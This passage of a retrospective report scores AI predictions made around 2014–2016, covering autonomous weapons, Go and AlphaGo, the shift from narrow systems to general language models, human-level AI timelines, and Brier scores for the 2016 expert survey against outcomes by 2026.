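In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter on autonomous weapons through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were among the thousands who signed it. The letter defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. This included, for example, a small armed drone that searches for people who fit a description, but not drones whose targets a person chooses. The letter warned that such weapons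 would be feasible "within years, not decades".

This claim was about feasibility, and part of it was already true. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars without a person approving each attack. But the Harpy can find a radar by the signal it emits, and finding people or vehicles by sight is much harder.

The earliest well-known case after the letter is from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that government-aligned forces had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drones as able to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had chosen their own targets in that battle or killed anyone.

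The evidence from Ukraine is stronger. Many drones there can steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts the radio link, but a person has usually picked the target, so these drones fall outside the letter's definition. David Hambling's *Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight* (*New Scientist*, 2023), published eight years after the letter, reports that the makers of one Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, said it had found and attacked targets by itself on a small scale. Even if one doubts the company's account, the components were plainly ready for a well-resourced army to combine, so the claim gets the mark "right".

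The letter also predicted that if a major military power went ahead with developing autonomous weapons, they would become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov rifle. Cheap drones have spread that widely, but most still depend on a person to choose the target. The prediction had no deadline, so it could still come true.

Diplomacy moved more slowly than the technology. The letter called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, and governments had already begun discussing the subject at the UN. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the conference did not decide whether the text would be binding. The United States had proposed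 a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

### The marks

| Claim | Source | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are poor supervisors of nearly autonomous cars | Google, 2015 | At the time | Investigators found many drivers who did not react to visible hazards | Right |
| Cars that drive with no human intervention | Google, 2015 | 2020, its target for the market | No driver since 2020, but remote staff still advise the cars | Right for the driver, too early for all human help |
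| The best chess player is a person with a computer | Kelly, 2014 | At the time | A computer alone won a mixed tournament in 2017 | Right at the time, at best |
| In many applications a team beats a person or a machine alone | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | None | Teams did worse than the better partner on average | Unmarkable |
| Digital assistants will soon do without hidden staff | Facebook and x.ai, 2015–2016 | None given | M closed in 2018, and later agents still work under human direction | Too early if "soon" means by 2020, otherwise unmarkable |
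| Agents outside human control take part in 5% of transactions | Gartner, 2015 | 2020 | Not yet | Too early |
| Autonomous weapons feasible within years, not decades | Open letter, 2015 | About 2035 at the latest | Reported use in Ukraine by 2023 | Right |
| Autonomous weapons as common as the Kalashnikov | Open letter, 2015 | None | Cheap drones are common, but people choose most targets | Open |

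## Whether AI would stay limited to single tasks

A system can need very little supervision and still do only one kind of task. In 2014–2016, people debated separately whether a single system would ever handle many kinds, and a board game played a large part in that debate.

### The surprise in Go

In May 2014 *Wired* published an article by Alan Levinovitz about Go, the best-known board game at which people could still beat computers. He asked Rémi Coulom, who had written a leading program called Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a head start. Coulom guessed about ten years and added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo won all five games against the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Coulom's guess was too long, with a timing ratio of about 0.18.

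Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) also put the earlier expectation at "at least a decade". In 1997 *The New York Times* had suggested a hundred years or more (quoted by Wei in *Notch one more for computers*). The wait was less than nineteen years, so the ratio of predicted to actual time was almost the same as for Coulom's guess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue, came much closer in 2007, when he predicted a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. But he expected it to win by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had, and AlphaGo worked differently.

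The pessimists had good reasons. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and score the resulting positions with a formula based largely on the pieces left. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explained why this failed in Go. A player may have more than 250 possible moves, against about 40 in chess, and nobody could write a good scoring formula because the value of each stone depends on all the others. The best programs instead played random games from a position to the end and counted the wins. If a program won 73% of the random games after move A and 54% after move B, it rated A higher. This method had brought programs to the level of a very strong amateur, but progress had slowed. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto expected machines to match the best human players "eventually" but gave no date.

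AlphaGo learned the judgement that nobody could write down. Silver and Hassabis (2016) described in *AlphaGo* how DeepMind trained a network on 30 million moves from expert games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The program then improved by playing against itself. Another network learned to estimate the winner from the board position, so the search could concentrate on a few promising moves.

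Coulom and his colleagues had based their predictions on a method whose progress was slowing, and the breakthrough came from a different method backed by a large company. There was some warning in December 2014, when Chris Maddison and colleagues published a network that picked the same move as the expert 55% of the time. That result was a reason to shorten Coulom's guess.

The result showed much less about generality. Go gives a program exact rules, unlimited free practice and a clear result, and very few jobs offer all of these. In May 2016, Etzioni warned that AlphaGo's kind of AI would be difficult to apply elsewhere (Fortune, 2016). The main American association of AI researchers told the White House that such successes had created a false impression of general, transferable intelligence. Its letter is excerpted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published by the Machine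 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the long-term risks of AI.

Some of the press went further. The day before the Lee Sedol match, *Game over?* (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016) cited experts who thought that ever faster computers could make machines smarter than people within decades. That August the London Review of Books (2016) called DeepMind's game-learning algorithm "almost completely generic", because the company had also used it to cut the cost of cooling a Google data centre. That description fit the learning method but not any trained program. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to master Go, chess and shogi, but it needed a separately trained network for each game.

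### Why researchers expected a separate system for each task

The Stanford panel for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence accurately described AI in 2016 when it said that each application needed years of research and had to be built separately. The panel did not say how long this would remain true, but its report was about life up to 2030, so a reader could easily have assumed that the pattern would last until then.

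Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, gave the main reason to expect that AI would stay limited to single tasks. Almost all recent progress had come from supervised learning, which needs huge numbers of labelled examples. Detecting people in photographs required tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and speech recognition required tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. A company that wanted to automate another task therefore had to collect another set of labelled data, and the resulting program could do only that task. Ng allowed that a breakthrough might change this, but saw no clear path to one.

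In the same article, Ng wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, "we can probably automate it" with AI either now or in the near future. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous list of failed predictions, marks this much-quoted rule of thumb as a miss because such automation was still narrow and unreliable in 2021. However, Ng never mentioned 2021, and he called the rule "highly imperfect" in a talk quoted by Kras.

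Ng's examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and finding abusive posts. Current models can do both, although companies still employ people to check the results, because mistakes can have serious consequences and people disagree about what counts as suspicious or abusive. The rule is about what is feasible, so it was right if ten years counts as the near future, and can't be judged otherwise. Ng did not write that AI could not do tasks that need longer thought, though some readers took the rule that way. That reading has proved false, because models now finish long software tasks.

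### How one model came to do many tasks

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had a better idea of what was missing. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning without labels was the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and learning from rewards, which AlphaGo had used to improve, was the cherry. Soon after the Lee Sedol match he wrote that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake.

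He based the comparison on how much information each method gives a machine. At a conference in Barcelona that December, he estimated that a reward provides a few bits now and then, a human label provides between 10 and 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing parts of a video provides millions of bits per example. He argued that most learning would therefore have to come from unlabelled data. Researchers now call this self-supervised learning because the answers come from the data itself. The training program hides part of an example, and the model tries to fill it in.

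LeCun gave no date, but he was right about the direction. He was less right about the material, because he concentrated on images and video and the breakthrough came from text. A language model reads the words so far and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with pieces of words.) Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error:

loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)] / n

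Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word given 0.01 adds 4.6. Nobody has to label the training text, so it can include a large part of the internet.

Training a model on the single task of predicting the next word gives it broad ability because text covers so many subjects. The model needs some geography to predict the word after "The capital of Mongolia is", French-to-English translation to continue a French sentence followed by "In English:", and arithmetic to continue "17 + 25 =".

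The change took about five years. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a training passage at once, which made it practical to train on huge amounts of text. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, learned from unlabelled text but still needed further training for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable numbers. A user could describe a task in words, add a few examples and get an answer without training the model further.

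GPT-3 was still awkward to use because it continued text and did not reliably follow requests. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this in three steps. People wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the first model learned to give answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, that November.

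Training still required labels, but far fewer for each task. The first step used about 13,000 requests covering many kinds of task, probably fewer examples than Ng's program needed just to detect people in photographs. Rewards have also become more important than LeCun suggested when he compared them to a cherry. Since 2024, companies have trained models extensively on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which is close to how AlphaGo practised.

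Etzioni thought a school science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds was a better measure of AI than a game because it covered a fairly broad range of tasks, and in 2016 AI systems routinely failed it, according to Inverse. The best entry in a contest his institute ran that year scored about 59%. In 2019 the institute's own program scored more than 90% on the exam's multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and much of the improvement came from language models trained on unlabelled text.

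The researchers who expected AI to stay limited to single tasks were mostly right about the systems of 2016. They underestimated how much this limit came from the need for labelled data, and how much would change once a model could learn from text that people had written for other purposes.

### How broad the models are in 2026

The best evidence that AI is not limited to single tasks is a single model that does unrelated work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49. Carter Church, an engineer, spent six hours using the same model to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals (AFP, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026).

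Other general-purpose models have done comparable work in mathematics and software. *Quantifying the Mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that during a six-month wave of AI results, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

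Specialized biology models used to do protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported evidence that proteins based on designs by the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 bound to all five targets in laboratory tests. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs worked. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so this is weaker evidence of generality than the physics result.

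Nobody spent years building a separate system for each of these jobs. If the Stanford panel's description was also a forecast for the years up to 2030, it has failed.

But apart from the laboratory tests, all of this work happens on a screen, and much of it has answers that someone can check. Progress in the physical world has been slower. The panel expected technical problems and the cost of reliable machinery to limit home robots to narrowly defined jobs "for the foreseeable future", and so far it has been right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, predicted that humanoid home robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product" (Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*). When the journalist Joanna Stern tried one of these robots, 1X's Neo, in 2025, a company employee wearing a headset controlled it from another room. The Stanford project's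 latest report, released in November 2026, lists AI that acts through a physical body among the field's open grand challenges.

The availability of training data helps to explain both the success of language models and this delay. The internet contains trillions of words but no comparable record of how hard to grip a wet glass. A robot can practise in simulation, but simulations leave out much of what happens in a kitchen, and practising in a real kitchen is slow and breaks things.

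### Forecasts of human-level AI

The White House's National Science and Technology Council considered it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to a person's within 20 years, or by October 2036. That would require much more than doing many tasks. The council supported its caution with earlier predictions that had failed. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected computers to beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

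The claim is still unresolved, but the council's own evidence did not fit "very unlikely" well. The council cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years after the council's deadline. It rightly called such predictions highly uncertain, but that uncertainty is a poor basis for a confident forecast in either direction.

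In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey that included the 100 most-cited authors in AI, 29 of whom replied. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), this group's median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Machines had not reached that level by 2024, which is consistent with a 10% forecast and gives it a Brier penalty of only 0.01. It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2050 and 2070.

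Etzioni thought such surveys gave a misleading impression, so he ran his own in March 2016. It went to 193 fellows of the association that had written to the White House. The association names people fellows for long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni asked when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages for the 80 people who replied, which correspond to these numbers.

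| Answer | Share | People | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | The period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | Open until March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | Open |
| Never | 25% | 20 | Open |

The fellows were right to reject the first answer. The other results are less informative than they seem, because the fellows were not asked for probabilities. Someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 could still reasonably choose "more than 25 years".

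Etzioni concluded that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and that most experts did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll had no question about threats, and that Russell had answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. They also argued that the results were consistent with the earlier survey, in which more than half of the most-cited authors had put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Etzioni answered that his article had offered unique data and that time would tell. Dafoe and Russell had the better argument about what the poll could show, but that does not make the fellows' dates wrong.

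Bostrom was more cautious about dates than his reputation suggests. He thought the surveys gave too little weight to late dates, and that a 10% chance of human-level AI not arriving by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), which also called for more work on the risks, similarly put human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. It argued for starting early because the safety work might take decades. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, it will have come sooner than these writers expected, but they will have been right to want an early start on safety work.

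In November 2014, Musk wrote in a comment on the website Edge that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site. If he meant that an AI would threaten humanity, his date was too early, since none had done so by November 2024. If he meant only that there would be a risk, no outcome could prove him wrong. His better-known description of AI as probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence had no date, so it can't be judged right or wrong.

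Brooks was at the other extreme. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. The first claim is still open and, unless it fails, will stay open for a few hundred years. The second can't be judged because he gave no test for a lizard's intentions.

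Brooks's technical reasons are easier to check. He argued that deep learning might let a machine recognize a cat, but would not help it to know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, to explain how it knew something, or to work out what would follow if that thing were false. Language models, which are deep networks, now routinely answer all three kinds of question. Even in 2013, simple networks trained on text gave similar numerical representations to words with similar meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". Brooks put "know" in quotation marks, so he could reply that language models only appear to know these things, but he would then need a way to test for knowledge other than by checking their answers.

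Brooks (2017) offered a clearer test. He wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and he used this to show how far AI was from improving itself. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2017, but four years later OpenAI's Codex could write correct solutions to more than a quarter of a set of short programming problems. Models now write most of the code at leading AI companies.

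MIRI identified a contradiction in Brooks's 2014 essay. Brooks wrote that AI with intentions of its own would most likely take centuries. But he also cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that nobody knew when it would come. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the analysis, replied that the sensible conclusion was to be less confident both that such AI was near and that it was far off. This criticism has held up well, and it applies equally to Musk's ten-year prediction.

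The Stanford panel was more careful than Brooks, writing that machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" were unlikely in the near future. That claim is right if the near future means by 2021. Even today's agents may not meet the description. They can pursue a goal for hours or days, but people normally set the goal.

### Whether general AI has arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, argued that the models of the time were already general because they could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and take on tasks their makers had not planned for. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and limited but still general-purpose. On this view, a system's generality depends on the range of tasks it can take on, even if it makes many mistakes.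 The results of 2026 make the argument much stronger, because the models now do expert work across much of that range.

Sceptics want more than a wide range of tasks before they call an AI general. Marcus predicted that AI would not reach general intelligence in 2026 or 2027. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how far away it is by scoring models on ten equally weighted human mental abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision. A score of 100% meant matching a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which people need to get better at a job over months. Because the score more than doubled in about two and a half years and the latest figure is already out of date, the results are stronger evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, as sceptics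 argue, than that general intelligence is far off.

Much of the disagreement is about where to put the bar, and the forecasters of the period put it in very different places.

| Standard | Who used it | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| One system that serves many purposes | Stanford panel | Yes, for work on a screen |
| At least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks | White House council | Disputed |
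| Does most human professions as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom | No, because many need skilled physical work |
| Much smarter than the best people in practically every field | Etzioni's poll, after Bostrom | No |

Researchers told the council in 2016 that general AI might be getting close if a single method came to cover applications that had previously needed several, or if what a machine learned in one area helped it in others. Both have happened. Another sign they suggested was a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person, but no robot can do this yet. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarizes his later list of warning signs, which included self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited language tests. In one such test, a program has to work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it. Language models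 had largely solved that test by about 2020, and driverless cars now operate in some cities.

These signs are consistent with AI becoming general in mental work before physical work, which few people predicted in 2016. The council's definition covers only mental tasks, so its forecast could fail even if good home robots don't exist. With ten years left, "very unlikely" looks overconfident, but the forecast has not failed yet because the models still perform unevenly across the full range of tasks in the definition.

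### The marks

| Claim | Source | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine beats a top Go player in about ten years | Coulom, 2014 | About 2024 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | Too late |
| Each application needs years of research and its own construction | Stanford panel, 2016 | At the time | One model now does many kinds of work | Right for 2016, too late if it covers the years to 2030 |
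| Home robots stay limited to narrow jobs | Stanford panel, 2016 | 2030, if "foreseeable" means the panel's period | No general home robot is in ordinary use | Open |
| Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely in the near future | Stanford panel, 2016 | None given | Agents pursue goals that people set | Right if it means by 2021, otherwise unmarkable |
| AI can probably automate one-second mental tasks | Ng, 2016 | "Near future" | Feasible for his examples | Right if ten years is near, otherwise unmarkable |
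| Most learning will need no labels | LeCun, 2016 | None | General-purpose models learn largely from unlabelled text | Right |
| Broad human-level intelligence is very unlikely within 20 years | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | October 2036 | Disputed | Open |
| No superintelligence within 10 years | All 80 fellows in Etzioni's poll, 2016 | March 2026 | None | Right |
| No superintelligence within 25 years | 74 of the 80 fellows, 2016 | March 2041 | None yet | Open |
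| No malevolent AI for a few hundred years | Brooks, 2014 | None exact | None yet | Open |
| At best a lizard's intentions within 30 years | Brooks, 2014 | 2044 | He gave no test | Unmarkable |
| 50% chance that AI can do most professions | Most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2050 | Not yet | Open |
| More than a 10% chance of no human-level AI | Bostrom, 2014 | 2075 | Not yet | Open |
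| Risk of something seriously dangerous within ten years | Musk, 2014 | November 2024 | No AI had threatened humanity | Too early if he meant that, otherwise unmarkable |

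## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, marked after ten years

Most of the dates that experts gave for human-level AI are still decades away, so it is too early to judge those forecasts. One survey from 2016 is easier to check because it also covered 32 smaller tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Researchers estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

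### The survey and its two kinds of question

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to reply. Those who replied had fewer citations on average than a sample of those who did not (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). These differences probably matter little, because neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a respondent gave for human-level AI.

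The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, even if none wanted to. This makes it hard to prove that a task is not yet feasible. If nobody has built a robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop worker, that may be because nobody can or because nobody has tried hard enough.

Each person considered four of the tasks, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people answered for any one task. Half the people estimated in how many years a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions should give the same forecast. Someone who thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible within ten years should answer "ten years" for the 50% chance in the first question and "50%" for the ten-year period in the second.

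### How the wording moved the answers

In practice the answers differed, sometimes by a lot. For folding laundry, the typical person asked for a year thought the chance would reach 90% in ten years, while the typical person asked for a probability put the chance within ten years at 55%. For telephone banking, the figures were 90% and 40%.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to both questions for every task. For 24 of the 32, one of the median years was exactly ten, so the two answers can be compared directly. When researchers were asked for a probability, the median chance was lower for 15 of these tasks, the same for five and higher for four. One of those four was a robot that could assemble any LEGO set, which they rated slightly more likely.

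The forecasts differed in the same way for human-level AI, which Grace and colleagues defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers put the chance of it arriving within 40 years at 50% when asked for a year, but at 30% when asked for a probability.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks had a much larger effect. Some respondents first gave dates for the automation of four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, then for a job they expected to be among the last to go, and finally for all jobs. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both kinds of question and got an even chance that machines would do every task within 45 years and every job within 122 years. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was proportionally larger at 20 years, with a median chance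 of 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all jobs. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the words "every task" do not, but nobody has established the cause.

Any single date for human-level AI quoted from this survey depends on which of its questions is used. The forecasts for smaller tasks are better evidence, because respondents pictured something more specific and many of their answers can now be checked against events.

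### The first score, in 2023

Levermore (2023), who worked at the research group Rethink Priorities, was the first to publish a full score for the 32 tasks, using the answers to the year question. He compared what someone had publicly done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, with the forecasts for five and a half years, because "feasible" gives a laboratory up to a year to do the work. He judged that 10 had been done, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

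To find how many the researchers had expected, he estimated by eye the chance they gave each task at five and a half years. Then he added up the chances:

(4 × 0.05) + (14 × 0.15) + (6 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.55) + (2 × 0.80) + (1 × 0.90) = 9.35

The first term means that four tasks each had about a 5% chance, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Levermore gives the total as about 9, very close to the 10 he counted.

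Levermore used a cruder rule for the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance in three years and a 50% chance in ten, their implied chance at five and a half years was probably somewhere in between, but he rounded it down to 10%. He also used 10% for the few tasks whose chance was still below that. The rule makes the researchers look more doubtful than they were, so the rounded chances add up to only 6.8 tasks expected to be achieved. Readers can recompute the score from his published table of tasks.

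| Chance after rounding | Tasks | Done by 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, an average of 0.21 across 32 tasks. His first version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave 0.19. Within days he changed two marks, deciding that no program had beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II and that ChatGPT could explain a game-playing program's moves. The first change didn't affect the total, because a 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the task has been achieved. The second raised the penalty on one task from 0.01 to 0.81, which accounts for the whole correction.

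Levermore thought the researchers had done fairly well, because moving all their dates in either direction would have made the score worse. If they had forecast that every task would take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, they would have scored 0.29. Applying his rounding rule to his table narrows the gaps, with scores of 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones, but the original dates still score best. He also shuffled the dates among the tasks at random and got 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

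The score is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. With hindsight, giving every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The score also depends on a few debatable marks. Levermore counted the school essay as not done, three months after ChatGPT came out. He also counted beating professional testers at all Atari games as not done, although DeepMind had a strong claim to have done it in 2020. If he had counted both as done, the score would have been 0.26 and the researchers would have looked too cautious, with 12 tasks done against about 9 expected.

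His finding about the direction of the errors is more secure. AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. They had given the laundry-folding and StarCraft milestones about even odds of being met by then, and neither had been. They had thought it would take ten years to reach even odds of AI giving good answers to open-ended questions, but language models were already doing so.

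### The ten-year forecasts

The answers to the probability question came due in May and June 2026, so they need no rounding. The marks below are this report's own and cover 12 tasks in language, code, mathematics, games and robotics for which the public evidence is fairly clear. They use Levermore's standard, that someone has done the task in public. Choosing tasks this way tends to favor finished ones, since they usually leave clearer evidence than unfinished ones.

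The language tasks are the easiest to mark. For translation, the bar was someone fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator. In 2024 Jianhao Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators. For transcribing speech, the survey required only the level of a typical person, though in noisy places and with varied accents, and OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers in 2022. In a 2023 study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above those of school students. The survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant programs that looked for copied text, not AI writing.

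The coding task was to write readable Python for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, which sorts a list. OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021. The mathematics task was to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university contest. DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, while the best student scored 90.

Results on the survey's game milestones were mixed. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, but it was not shown to beat the best players half the time, and it did not play from video of the screen, which the survey required. No published program has beaten the best Go players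 after training on only as many games as a person plays.

Of the survey's robotics tasks, the one that sounded hardest, running 5 kilometres faster than the best humans, was achieved first. In April 2026 a two-legged robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon course in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. It averaged about 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than the human 5-kilometre road record of just under 13 minutes. Robots can also fold clothes, but none has publicly matched a shop worker's speed and neatness on ordinary garments, and none can assemble an arbitrary LEGO set from its instructions.

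| Task | Chance given in 2016 | Done? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 50% | Yes | 0.2500 |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Write a good school history essay | 25% | Yes | 0.5625 |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | Yes | 0.2500 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | Yes | 0.9025 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Yes | 0.2500 |
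| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | Yes | 0.0900 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 70% | No | 0.4900 |
| Beat the best Go players with human-sized training | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 55% | No | 0.3025 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | No | 0.3306 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 kilometres | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |

For the Putnam, for example, the squared gap is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. The 12 gaps add up to 4.0506, so the score is:

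4.0506 / 12 ≈ 0.34

This is a poor score. Saying 50% every time would have given 0.25, and even someone certain that all 12 tasks would be feasible would have scored 0.33. The forecast probabilities add up to 5.4 tasks, but eight have been done. The rise from 0.21 doesn't show that the researchers' forecasts became less accurate after 2023, because Levermore scored more tasks, used the other question and rounded the answers.

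Some of the marks are arguable. A rich laboratory could perhaps have finished the StarCraft task, or built a fast enough laundry robot, within a year of June 2026, which would make those tasks feasible under the survey's definition. The running robot was timed over a longer distance and did not race the fastest people. Changing all three marks in the researchers' favour lowers the score to 0.26, still no better than answering 50% each time. The Python and Atari marks are also arguable, because Codex was trained on a great deal of sorting code and 57 games are not all the Atari games. Neither mark affects the score, because the researchers gave both tasks 50%.

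Two tasks with extreme forecasts are missing because the evidence on them is less clear. The researchers gave a 5% chance that programs would routinely think up and prove theorems good enough for top journals. AI has since proved many important results, but mostly on problems that people had posed. The researchers also gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds. Levermore found that this had not happened by 2023, and few laboratories have cared about it. The score for all 14 tasks would be between 0.29 and 0.41, depending on how one marks these two.

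The errors differ by field.

| Field | Tasks | Expected | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, code and mathematics | 5 | 1.95 | 5 |
| Games | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |

The researchers' forecasts were least accurate for language, code and mathematics, and the Putnam alone accounts for more than a fifth of the total penalty. Games had clearly lagged behind the forecasts in Levermore's count, but by 2026 the number of game tasks achieved matched the number predicted. The total for robotics was also about right, but the researchers expected laundry and LEGO before the race. A race tests fast movement along a known route, while laundry and LEGO require a robot to handle many different objects precisely.

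The year question would not have produced better forecasts. With Levermore's rounding, its answers score 0.37 on the same 12 tasks, mostly because they put laundry and StarCraft at 90%. Twelve tasks are too few to decide which question to use in future, and each forecast here is the median of answers from only about 12 to 23 people.

### A press error about Go

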